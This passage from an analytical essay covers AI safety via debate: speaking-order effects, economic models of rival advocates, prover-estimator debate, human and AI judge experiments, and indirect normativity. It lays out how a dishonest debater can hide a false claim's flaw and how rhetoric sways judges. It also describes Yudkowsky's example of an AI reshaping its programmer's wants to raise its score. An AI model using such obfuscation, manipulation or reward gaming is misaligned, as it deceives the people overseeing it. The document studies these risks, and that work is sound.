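Swapping sides and holding the debate twice also balances the advantage of going last. If A and B are equally strong and the judge starts at 0.5, the average is 0.50, which seems fair. If B removed only 50% of the judge's credence instead of 60%, the two debates would end at 0.40 and 0.70, and the average of 0.55 would favor yes. But each debate needs a fresh judge, because the order of the debates would affect someone who heard both. With equally strong debaters, a judge who heard A, B, B, A would finish at 0.65, and one who heard B, A, A, B would finish at 0.35. Irving and colleagues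 would ask a single judge which debater did better overall, and the judge's memory of the first debate could affect that comparison.

The third remedy is a handicap like komi, the extra points that the second player receives in Go. Adding 0.18 to the first speaker's side would make the two orders agree at 0.50 in the example. But the right handicap depends on the arguments. The gap between the two orders is 0.36 here but would be 0.09 if each argument had half its strength, which would make a handicap of 0.18 four times too large. A designer would have to know how strongly the judge reacts to the arguments before setting a fair handicap.

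Longer debates make the problem slightly worse for this judge, even though each side gets more chances to reply. The gap between the two orders grows from 0.36 with one turn each to 0.42 with two. Irving and colleagues anticipate this kind of failure. They want later statements to have less and less effect, and they suggest asking judges for their opinion along the way. If the judge is still changing sides near the end, debate is not working for that question.

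Giving one side more turns than the other can also change the verdict. In the table's third row, the advocate for yes opens with the weaker argument, C, and saves A for the end. Opening with A would lead to 0.456, which is a verdict of no.

Cross-examination deals with evasion more than with order. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debaters who made an ambiguous statement early and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question this copy later, and the copy can't tailor its answers because it doesn't know how the debate has developed. This makes it much harder for a debater to change its story, but it would not help with A and B, because their meanings are clear and their effects depend on which comes last.

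### What rival advocates reveal

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, usually with a listener who interprets evidence well. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, the listener can verify what the parties say. Competition may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated, knows which variables matter and knows what the parties want, because such a listener can treat silence as bad news. For example, a buyer who knows that a seller could prove a car is in good condition will be suspicious if the seller offers no proof. If the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, though it helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

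Debate creates this opposition, and *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows why it can be so effective. In the paper's model, the advocates choose which studies to commission, and the listener sees all the designs and results and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the listener will say yes if their credence is above 0.5, and it is now 0.6. Without further evidence, the advocate for yes will win. If the truth were revealed, that advocate would win only 60% of the time, so the advocate for no prefers to reveal it. At a credence of 0.4, the roles are reversed. One side therefore almost always has a reason to reveal more, and when both choose their studies simultaneously, the truth is revealed in every equilibrium except in special cases. This result can fail if only a very limited range of studies is available.

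The order of moves can matter even for this ideal listener, because it affects what the advocates disclose. In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) let each advocate see the studies that earlier ones have designed. They find that moving in sequence can't produce a more informative result than moving simultaneously if the advocates don't randomize their choices and can coordinate their studies' results in any way they like. Without those conditions, sequential moves sometimes reveal more. In *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2018) also favor simultaneous disclosure, because advocates have less incentive to disclose when they know what others have reported. But they warn that full disclosure may not be a robust outcome if it goes against the advocates' own interests.

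Li and Norman also show that the advocates will reveal all the information, whatever order they speak in, if at least one of them prefers that the truth be revealed whenever the listener holds one of the relevant uncertain beliefs. The two advocates in the example with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 meet this condition. The model assumes that all the advocates have access to the same information, which may be nearly true of two copies of one AI model but would not be true of advocates with different sources. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (2022) identifies cases in which order matters when each of two advocates knows only part of the truth. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) also drops the assumption that all the advocates observe the same facts.

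Extra rounds add almost nothing in Li and Norman's model, because an advocate can disclose any amount of information in one turn. They suggest that real debates need several rounds partly because people can take in only so much at once. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, put such a limit at the center of their model. Five facts bear on a decision, and each supports one of two sides. The listener wants to choose the side with at least three facts in its favor, but has time to hear only two. The debaters know all five, cannot lie, and may present only facts that support their own side. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, and the best rules for each format get the following numbers wrong:

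| Format | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts | 4 |
| Both present one fact simultaneously | 5 |
| One presents a fact, then the other replies | 3 |

Here taking turns is better than moving simultaneously, because a reply can reveal more than its literal content. Under one optimal rule, the only successful reply to fact 1 is fact 2, and the only successful reply to fact 3 is fact 4. If the second debater answers fact 1 with fact 3, the listener infers that fact 2 was not available, and the first debater wins. If the first debater opens with fact 3 and the second answers with fact 1, the first debater wins again. The same two facts lead to opposite decisions depending on their order, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has this feature. Some order effects may therefore sensibly use information about why a debater chose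 one reply over another. The order effect in the running example can't be justified this way, because the person responds the same way whoever chose the order.

Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a format that produces no mistakes. The first debater names three facts as favorable, without having to prove them, and the second wins only by proving that one of the three is unfavorable, so the listener has to check only one fact. AI debate also relies on limiting what has to be checked. Alice commits herself to a whole case and Bob has to attack only its weakest point, but he has to know where that point is.

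### False cases with flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build a case whose flaw neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none by choosing a suitable number X and asserting that

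1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X;
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false but can't say which, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing whether a number has factors is easy but finding them is hard. The physics cases worried them more because the false arguments looked like honest ones.

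They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement M that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "M" and "if M, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if M is false, and the second if M is true. The debater can split each assertion in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of them false. A judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which is also what a dishonest critic would say about a long and correct argument.

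Perfect players would find the false step in an obfuscated argument, so obfuscation doesn't change the value of the game, but it may keep real systems from reaching that value. If a designer defines the correct answer by perfect play, the target is definite but the AI may be unable to compute it. Defining it by the best play of limited systems may reward false cases.

### A debate in which one side gives probabilities

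In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to remove this advantage by giving the two systems different jobs, prover and estimator.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
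4. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low, compared with what the new probabilities imply.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim to break down further, and the process repeats until the subclaims are simple enough for a person to judge.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false while remaining certain that one of them is. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's 90% estimate that it is true is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to about 0.01. An obfuscating prover gains very little because it can't point to a probability that is badly wrong.

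Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can limit the prover's average reward over many questions. An honest prover does well only if two further assumptions hold. The first is provability, which means that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. The second is stability, which means that if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from them has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small. Stability here describes the structure of an argument, not whether a verdict survives objections.

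Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones, would remove the majority. If those reversals fall on the favorable studies at random, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to disappear. The claim is then four times as likely to fail as any one favorable study, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct is much more fragile. Each step might have only a 1% chance of being wrong, but if the errors never coincide, one step is always wrong and the argument fails, so ρ is 100.

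Fragile arguments can be correct, as many mathematical proofs are, but the prover may lose with them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a correct fragile argument from an obfuscated one. They suggest that a computer could check mathematical subclaims separately. Such guarantees are also delicate. An error in the first version of their definition of stability invalidated the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected it.

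The proof also assumes, less conspicuously, that human judgment is an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same simple question. This assumption matters more for reflective verdicts. People may come close to meeting it when they check whether a number is prime, but the person in the running example does not, because how convincing they find B depends on what they heard before it. Breaking a large question into small ones helps with path dependence only if the answers to the small ones don't depend on the path.

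### When winning is all that "correct" means

For a question about primes, anyone can compare the result of a debate with the true count, at least in small cases. If liars keep winning, the designer knows the judge or the rules need to change. For a question such as whether euthanasia is ever right, a designer who doubts there is an independent answer may define the correct answer as the one that wins under best play. Debate then finds the correct answer by definition, and no result could show that the rules were bad. In the running example, 0.32 and 0.68 are both correct in this sense, each under its own rules.

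Irving and colleagues raised the issue only briefly. They ask whether debate can persuade people to give up moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, and they propose experiments on moral questions where the judge is biased. Both ideas assume a standard other than the judge's verdict. One possible standard is the judge's view after longer reflection, but that is what the designer was hoping to define.

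Barnes and Christiano changed their rules so that judges decide which of two answers is better, since "true" is often ambiguous. This makes debate easier to apply to questions of value, but it relies on the judge's comparisons being consistent. In the vacation example, Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge picks the better one. If the judge's preferences form a ranking, Alice's only safe choice is the best destination, and the debate finds it. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, Bob can beat any choice Alice makes because he speaks second. Perfect play between equally strong debaters would not help, because there is no best destination.

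Many practical questions combine facts and values, and debate can help more with the facts. For example, two systems could debate whether national service reduces crime, and later statistics might show which was right. The person would still have to weigh less crime against less freedom, and their judgment might depend on which consideration they heard last. If it did, an accurate report would have to include the speaking order, as in "you would approve of national service if its supporters spoke last, and reject it if its opponents did".

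## Experiments on order and rhetoric in two-sided presentation

Experiments with trials, political messages and AI debates show that verdicts reached after hearing both sides often depend on who spoke first and how cleverly each side put its case, though results differ on which speaker benefits. Courts and parliaments let both sides speak partly in the hope that each will correct the other's exaggerations, so that the audience can judge the case on its merits. If this worked perfectly, neither speaking order nor rhetorical skill would affect the verdict.

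### Trials and political messages

Psychologists have disagreed for a century about how order affects persuasion. In 1925, Frederick Lund gave college students documents on both sides of a controversial issue and found that the one they read first influenced them more. In 1950, Cromwell found the opposite.

Findings from research on trials conflict in the same way. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) had two actors deliver the prosecution and defense arguments, and their audience found whatever came last the most convincing. Thibaut and Walker claimed that recency effects are pervasive in criminal trials. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that such experiments were too unlike real trials. Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony, and found a primacy effect instead.

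The order of evidence can also affect professional judges. Enescu and Kuhn sent 1,831 Swiss criminal judges a filmed mock trial with testimony from a forensic expert, an eyewitness and an alibi witness, using all six possible orders. They found a recency effect, but it came from a defense witness, so it may have depended on what that witness said as well as when the witness testified.

In two experiments, Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people competing political messages either together or separated by days or weeks. Messages received together cancelled each other out. When the messages were separated, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. *What a Difference a Day Made?*, a framing experiment with 1,324 people, found the same advantage for the latest of several competing news frames (presentations of an issue that emphasize one aspect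 of it).

Chong and Druckman also found that people who thought carefully about each message as it arrived kept more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier messages. Careful thought therefore reversed the usual order effect rather than removing it. Presenting both sides in one sitting seems safer, but if opposing messages always cancel out, people keep their original opinions even when one side has the better case.

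### Rhetoric in AI-written debates

When a language model writes both sides of a debate, researchers can change one side's style while keeping its evidence the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with four short detective stories, each with a known culprit. One AI argued that the culprit was guilty, and another accused the innocent character whom readers of the story had most suspected. The human judges had not read the story. They read an opening, an argument and a rebuttal from each side, with the same side going first each time, and then chose the guilty party. They earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

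Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, making 68 debates in all. In the altered debates, one side's argument and rebuttal targeted one of four weaknesses in human judgment:

- anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on early information;
- overlooking logical fallacies;
- trusting technical-sounding language;
- preferring longer answers.

Each kind of alteration appeared on both the true side and the false side of every story, in two versions.

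Each of the 369 judges read one debate. They chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side's text was altered and 49.7% when its opponent's was. Altering a side's text therefore shifted choices toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), half the 17.2-point difference between the two rates. The evidence was the same and the altered side was right in half the debates, so neither evidence nor correctness can explain the shift. The estimates for the four kinds of alteration ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment could not show whether any kind worked better than the others.

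However, judges chose the first side in 70.8% of plain debates, slightly more often than when that side's text was altered. Altering a side's text therefore helped only the second side, raising its share of verdicts from 29% to 50%. This could be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates, but it could also mean that rhetoric helps a side more when it would otherwise lose.

Noticing the rhetoric did not make judges more accurate. About 30% of the people who judged altered debates could identify the altered side afterward. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they found the culprit about as often (52% against 51%). A judge who marks down a suspiciously polished argument will reject some true arguments too. Familiarity with the particular technique did not protect judges from it. Many judges also saw bias in the plain debates, where there was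 none; 49% reported it there, compared with 55% in the altered debates.

Liu and colleagues first tested each altered debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the altered side and none moved away, so the 8.6 points measure the effect of alterations that had already swayed some judge. More importantly, the opponent's text stayed the same when the other side's text changed, so the opponent could not object to the new rhetoric. The experiment shows that rhetoric still sways judges who read two opposed cases, but not that an alert opponent would fail to counter it. However, a real debater might sway judges more, because the alterations were not tailored to individual judges and no system had been trained against human judges to find the most effective ones.

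### Four stories and two speaking orders

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues call this a large advantage for the first speaker and say that balancing the speaking order let them estimate it without confounding.

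But they balanced the order across stories, not within them. The side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the difference between 63% and 41% may partly reflect differences between the stories. The accuracy figures below cover only the judges who explained their decisions, about two-thirds of the total.

| Story | Position of the true side | Judges who were right |
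|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | first | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | first | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | second | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | second | 29% |

The last two stories have the same speaking order, but accuracy on them differs by 22 points, which is as large as the supposed effect of order. Differences between stories could therefore produce the whole result. If order had no effect and the two stories that put the true side first had been chosen at random, they would be the two easier stories one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two stories out of four. The reported significance level, below 0.001, depends on treating the 369 judges as independent evidence about order, but they all judged the same four stories.

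There is some evidence for a real order effect. Among the judges who gave explanations, the first side received 72%, 66%, 49% and 71% of the choices in the four stories. Yet the first side in *The Missing Briefcase* accused a suspect who had been chosen because readers found them suspicious, so it might have won from either position. The six language models used for screening also showed the opposite pattern from people. In the plain debates, they were right in 5 of 12 judgments when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. This is another reason for caution, although there were very few judgments and models may find different stories difficult than people do.

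Running every debate in both orders would separate the effect of order from the effect of story. The 8.6-point effect of rhetoric isn't confounded with story, because Liu and colleagues altered both the first and the second side in every story.

### Why different experiments favor different speakers

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the second debater in a sequential format won significantly more than half of the debates in five of six pairings of language models. Four models debated each other in every pairing, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. The experiment used 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. In each of three rounds, the second debater could read and answer what the first had just written.

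This advantage could come from the chance to reply, from a recency effect in the judge, or from both. Carro and colleagues could not separate the two by reversing the finished text, because the judge would then read each reply before the argument it answered. In Liu and colleagues' debates, neither side's main argument was a reply, and the rebuttals answered a fixed summary of the opponent's claim instead of the opponent's actual words. The second speaker still spoke last but had much less opportunity to adapt. Both this difference and the change from an AI judge to human judges could help explain the opposite results.

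*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) found a first-speaker advantage in discussions without a judge. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and the majority answer at the end became the group's answer. The models had no assigned sides and could change their answers. Each of ten model combinations discussed the same 798 questions twice, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

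Xu and colleagues measured influence on the questions where the stronger and weaker models had given different answers when working alone and the group ended up with one of those answers. The stronger model's answer prevailed 79.8% of the time when it answered first and 58.8% when it answered last. Because the questions were the same, differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap. But when the stronger model answered last, two copies of the weaker model had already answered, so it may have deferred to the majority rather than to the first speaker. When they instructed the stronger model to be less agreeable, its influence from last place rose by 9.6 points, which suggests that deference was part of the cause.

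Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models wrote opinions independently and then read them, with only the order of the opinions changed. The later opinions had more influence. The last opinion can therefore have an advantage when all of them are written beforehand, even though the first speaker has an advantage in a live discussion because everyone else responds to what it has said.

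| Experiment | Who decides | What a later speaker can do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | people | rebut a fixed claim and have the last word | apparently the first speaker, but order is mixed up with story |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | a language model | answer the opponent in every round and have the last word | usually the second speaker |
| Xu and colleagues | the speakers, by majority vote | read the other answers and adopt them | the first speaker |

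The experiments measure different effects of order, so their results don't contradict each other. A designer therefore can't use one experiment to decide how much to handicap the first or second speaker in another format.

### Human panels and simultaneous turns

A year later, an overlapping team (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided the reply advantage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by using simultaneous turns, and also produced each debate in two versions with the positions of the arguments swapped. Khan and colleagues had taken both precautions in 2024, when they found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see a text that the debaters had read. In the 2026 experiments, the debaters had no private text and differed from the judges only in knowing more about the subject.

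The five experiments involved 507 human judges and ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, the judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for one statement, true or false, while the judge asked it questions.

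| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from the two kinds of voting were statistically significant, while the other changes were not. This is encouraging evidence that two-sided argument can correct mistaken beliefs. The comparison with consultancy is less clear, because the debate group's accuracy started 10 points lower. It changed by about 19 points more than the consultancy group's, but ended only 9 points higher.

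Voting improved on individual judgment, perhaps because some judges' mistakes cancelled out. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups from judgments they had already collected, so the members did not have to meet. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, but it added almost 3 points both before and after the debate, so the gain from debate was about 19 points with or without the weights.

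In one experiment, discussion did not improve judges' accuracy. Small groups read a debate, answered, and then talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read the debate, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. After the discussion, it was 62%. Having groups vote without talking also avoids another source of path dependence, since nobody can speak first or win over the others.

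The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether judges' confidence is a useful guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that their judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. The most confident judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment were right less than half the time. The debates in that experiment often contained deliberately misleading rhetoric, which may have made judges feel certain of wrong answers, but the two experiments also used different questions and judges. Until someone tests this directly, a designer should not assume that weighting votes by confidence will help when debaters are trying to manipulate the judges.

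### Minority judges in AI panels

Carro and colleagues also had panels of three or seven AI judges deliberate after a debate. They instructed some judges to start from a correct general belief and others from a false one, and gave one side a one-judge majority. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who started from a correct belief gave up the right answer more often than minority judges who started from a false belief adopted it.

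| Panel | Correct-belief minority judges who gave up the right answer | False-belief minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The pattern reversed in the varied panels, which mixed models and gave them different demographic descriptions. The difference between the two kinds of panel was clear with seven judges but not statistically reliable with three. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive in uniform panels, or that the judges followed their instructions more firmly when those instructions contained a false belief. The second explanation would make the result less worrying for debate, because it concerns how the judges were set up rather than how persuasive false positions are.

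The uniform panels matter here because a designer might simulate several versions of one person and have them discuss a question. Such a panel would be fairly uniform, and the outcome could depend on which view happened to have a majority at the start. In panels of three copies, minority judges changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

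The AI judges also reacted to debates differently from people. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 judges further toward the beliefs they had been given. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those told to start from a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among those given a correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. A designer who replaces a person with a simulated person therefore has to check that the simulation starts with the same opinions and changes its mind when the person would.

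### Accuracy and independence from order

An increase in accuracy does not show that verdicts are independent of order. Let a be the share of judges who choose the correct answer when its advocate comes first, and b the share who choose it when its advocate comes second. With equal numbers in each order,

accuracy = (a + b)/2, and order gap = a − b.

The 57.6% accuracy after debate in the 2026 experiment would be the same if accuracy were 57.6% in both orders, or 75.6% in one and 39.6% in the other. Swapping positions only averages out the effect of order, so readers can't see the effect unless researchers report accuracy for each order separately.

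Order can change who wins without changing accuracy much, so measuring accuracy alone can miss most of its effect. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, moving the stronger model from last place to first raised its influence by 21 points but the group's accuracy only from 66.4% to 68.8%.

Even the order gap can hide a great deal. Some judges may switch toward whoever speaks first while others switch toward whoever speaks last, and these changes cancel out. The share of judges whose verdict depends on order can be anywhere from

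|a − b| to the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b.

Suppose that, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, 63% of judges are right when the true side comes first (a) and 41% when it comes second (b), and that order explains the whole difference. At least 22% of judges would give a different verdict in the other order. The share could be as high as 96%, if 59% were right only when the true side came first, 37% only when it came second, and 4% in either order. Experiments that show each person one order cannot narrow this range without further assumptions. Only AI judges can consider the same case afresh in both orders, as they did for Suttle and Lillis.

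For questions of value, accuracy may not be defined, so stability is one of the few things an experiment can measure. The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues provides some evidence on stability, because its AI judge considered each subjective question many times with different debaters and positions. Verdicts on the same question were somewhat more stable when the judge heard both sides. They agreed 85.9% of the time in sequential debates and 84.5% in simultaneous debates, compared with 77.7% in consultancy, where the judge heard only one side.

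These figures probably overstate how stable verdicts on contested questions would be. Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions and dropped 155 because at least one of the debating models changed its answer when the researchers reworded the question. A judge might waver on such questions too. The researchers also think the judge's prior beliefs explain much of the agreement. Stability counts in favor of debate only if good arguments can still change the judge's mind.

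## Defining the answer by one fixed process of reflection

The result of a debate over a question of value can depend on who speaks last, so it means little until someone has fixed the rules. A designer could go further and fix everything in advance: one person, one course of reflection and one stopping point. The correct answer is then whatever that process would produce. If s* is the chosen path, the target is

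T(q) = V(q, s*).

Defining the answer by one fixed process makes it path-independent, because the path the person actually takes does not affect it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for the broader strategy of specifying a goal or standard by the process that would produce it instead of by its content.

### A question that the AI cannot change

If the process isn't fixed, an AI may be able to change the person it is supposed to consult. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an AI told to "Do what I want". Its score is the amount of something that exists, doubled if the programmer wants it strongly. Twenty units of X, which the programmer wants weakly, are worth 20 points. If X is hard to obtain, the AI can do better by making the programmer strongly want Y, something easy to make such as iron atoms, and then producing 30 units of Y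 for 60 points.

Yudkowsky thinks no patch will repair this design. Even if the strength of the desire stops counting, the AI still has a reason to make the programmer want something it can be sure of supplying. A rule against changing the programmer would forbid conversation, since talking to people changes them. A ban on particular kinds of change would give the AI a reason to look for kinds the ban doesn't cover.

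He compares two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first works out what 2 + 3 is, and the second works out what it will itself display. The second can display 7, and 7 will then be correct. An AI that reports what people will conclude after talking to it is like the second calculator. In the running example, the AI can predict that the person will say yes and present B before A, or predict no and present A before B, and it will be right either way.

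A fixed question removes this freedom. For example, the designer could ask what the person, as they were last Monday with a credence of 0.5, would conclude after hearing A, B and C in alphabetical order. The answer is no, with a credence of 0.456, even if the AI has since persuaded the actual person of the opposite. The AI may predict this answer well or badly, but it can't change it.

The philosopher Toby Ord summarized Yudkowsky's view of morality as the claim that "I should do X" means "I would try to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejects this summary because anything the informed person decided to do would then be right. He thinks that "right" refers to a fixed question that people already care about, such as how to keep their friends from harm and how everyone can have more fun, even though nobody can write the question out in full. His objection also applies to a fixed process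 of reflection. Such a process protects the answer from the AI, but whatever the person inside it answers is correct by definition, even if they answer on a whim after a century of boredom.

### Christiano's 2012 specification

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) turned the idea into a precise goal for an AI. Christiano thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The goal has three parts.

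1. The person, H. The designers record the inputs and outputs of a particular human brain, and they define H as the simplest model that fits the records. They don't have to find this model, because the definition only has to pick it out.
2. The environment, T. H wakes up in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power and as much time as it needs.
3. The output, U. The process eventually produces a single number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as large as possible.

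Christiano explains in *formalizing value extrapolation* that an AI can try to increase the output of a fixed computation because the people inside the process can simulate the AI and base the number on what they see it do. An AI that behaves as they would like therefore gets a higher number. A question-answering AI could use a simpler version in which the process produces an answer and the AI reports it.

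Christiano expected H to begin by making the environment pleasant and creating companions, who could be copies of itself, models of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. This community could then spend centuries on the philosophy the designers had no time for.

Participants in *formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that it would go so well. The first person would have to found a society, keep it productive and stop everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. One participant thought this far too hard for anyone. Small early decisions about the environment could also have large effects later. For example, someone might innocently create an attractive companion, move on to more direct sources of pleasure and never return to the question. Another participant pointed out that the scheme would fail with a village fool and asked how anyone could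 know that a reasonably intelligent person is clever enough.

In a later comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano separated the 2012 proposal into two ideas. One was to put a model of a person in a box, which Christiano said had never been necessary. The other, which Christiano considered more important, was to work out what a person would actually do in a favorable environment. This second idea remained in the later versions.

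### Reasoning about a result without computing it

No real computer could run H for centuries in an environment with unlimited computing power, but the AI can instead reason about the likely result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the output to the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. This number is definite, although nobody could count that many primes, and the prime number theorem shows that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime. Similarly, an AI could be confident, without following people's reflections, that after centuries of reflecting they would not want it to torture anyone.

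*Indirect decision theory*, another of Christiano's essays, suggests defining the goal by how good a person would judge an action to be after idealized reflection, rather than how good they would judge a whole possible world to be. The AI would then estimate that judgment. Christiano doesn't expect this to simplify the AI's calculations, but he thinks the goal may be easier to define, because whole worlds are so large and complex that a person might have to become very different to evaluate them. To judge an action, the reflecting person needs to be only as wise as the AI, since the AI could not have chosen an action for a good consequence it can't foresee.

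This kind of reasoning gives the broad features of a result more easily than the details. The theorem about primes gives almost no information about whether the exact count is odd or even. Similarly, a contested moral question may have a definite answer to which the AI can assign only a 50% probability. The AI should then report that it doesn't know the verdict. Under the unanimity rule, by contrast, "undetermined" means that there is no single verdict to know.

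The AI also has to understand what the definition refers to. A participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* illustrated this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that identifies a file without revealing its contents. Suppose the designers replace the brain records in the definition with a hash of those records, and define H as the simplest model of whatever records have that hash. The definition still picks out the same person and the same number. But an AI that had only the formula could not recover the records, so it could not work out that the number had anything to do with human beings or that torture would lower it. Christiano hoped the AI would observe or question its designers to learn how the process was likely to turn out. This works only if the AI treats facts about the world as evidence about a piece of mathematics.

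### Answers that depend on other answers

Christiano adapted the approach to question answering in *implementing our considered judgment*. A person receives a question and has a few days to answer it. They can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They can also consult an oracle that immediately gives their own considered judgment on any other question. If J stands for the oracle's answers and R[J] for the answers the person gives with its help, then J is the person's considered judgment when

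J = R[J].

In other words, further reflection with the help of these answers leads back to the same answers.

This lets someone with only a few days per question solve very large problems. To decide whether White can win a chess position, the person asks the oracle about each position that White can reach in one move. Each answer comes from the same person considering that position in the same way, and this repeats until the game reaches a checkmate, which anyone can recognize. The person could therefore judge chess perfectly without being good at it. A four-year-old could not use this method because they would not know which questions to ask. Christiano thinks adults may be capable enough for this method to work on most questions, but admits they may not be.

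Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one J satisfies the equation if the answers can be random. Randomness is needed when someone asks the oracle the question they are considering and then gives the opposite answer. The only solution in that case is to say yes half the time.

The theorem does not guarantee a unique solution. Suppose a person thinks that euthanasia and assisted suicide are either both permissible or both impermissible, and answers each question by asking the oracle about the other. Answering yes to both and answering no to both each satisfy the equation, so the definition fails the test of definiteness until someone specifies which solution counts. The chess example avoids this problem when every line of play ends, but not when positions can repeat forever.

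Some solutions may also be harmful. Christiano describes an answer that acts like a virus: anyone who reads it repeats it as their answer to whatever question they are working on. An oracle that always gave this answer would satisfy J = R[J]. Christiano hopes that people would catch such answers by checking their reasoning in extreme detail, which takes little effort with the oracle's help. This depends on the checks removing errors faster than they introduce them.

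Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) is a later variant that uses a real episode instead of a simulated world. The AI sends a person a long random text file, and the person spends a day with it and sends back a reply. The AI starts to pursue its goal only after that day is over, so it can't interfere with what happened. The goal refers to what the person would have replied if the file had been different. The first imagined file might ask for a mathematical statement of human values. Each later file would contain the previous reply for the person to improve, until the person replied that the work was finished. Leake and Persson later worked on expressing the plan mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

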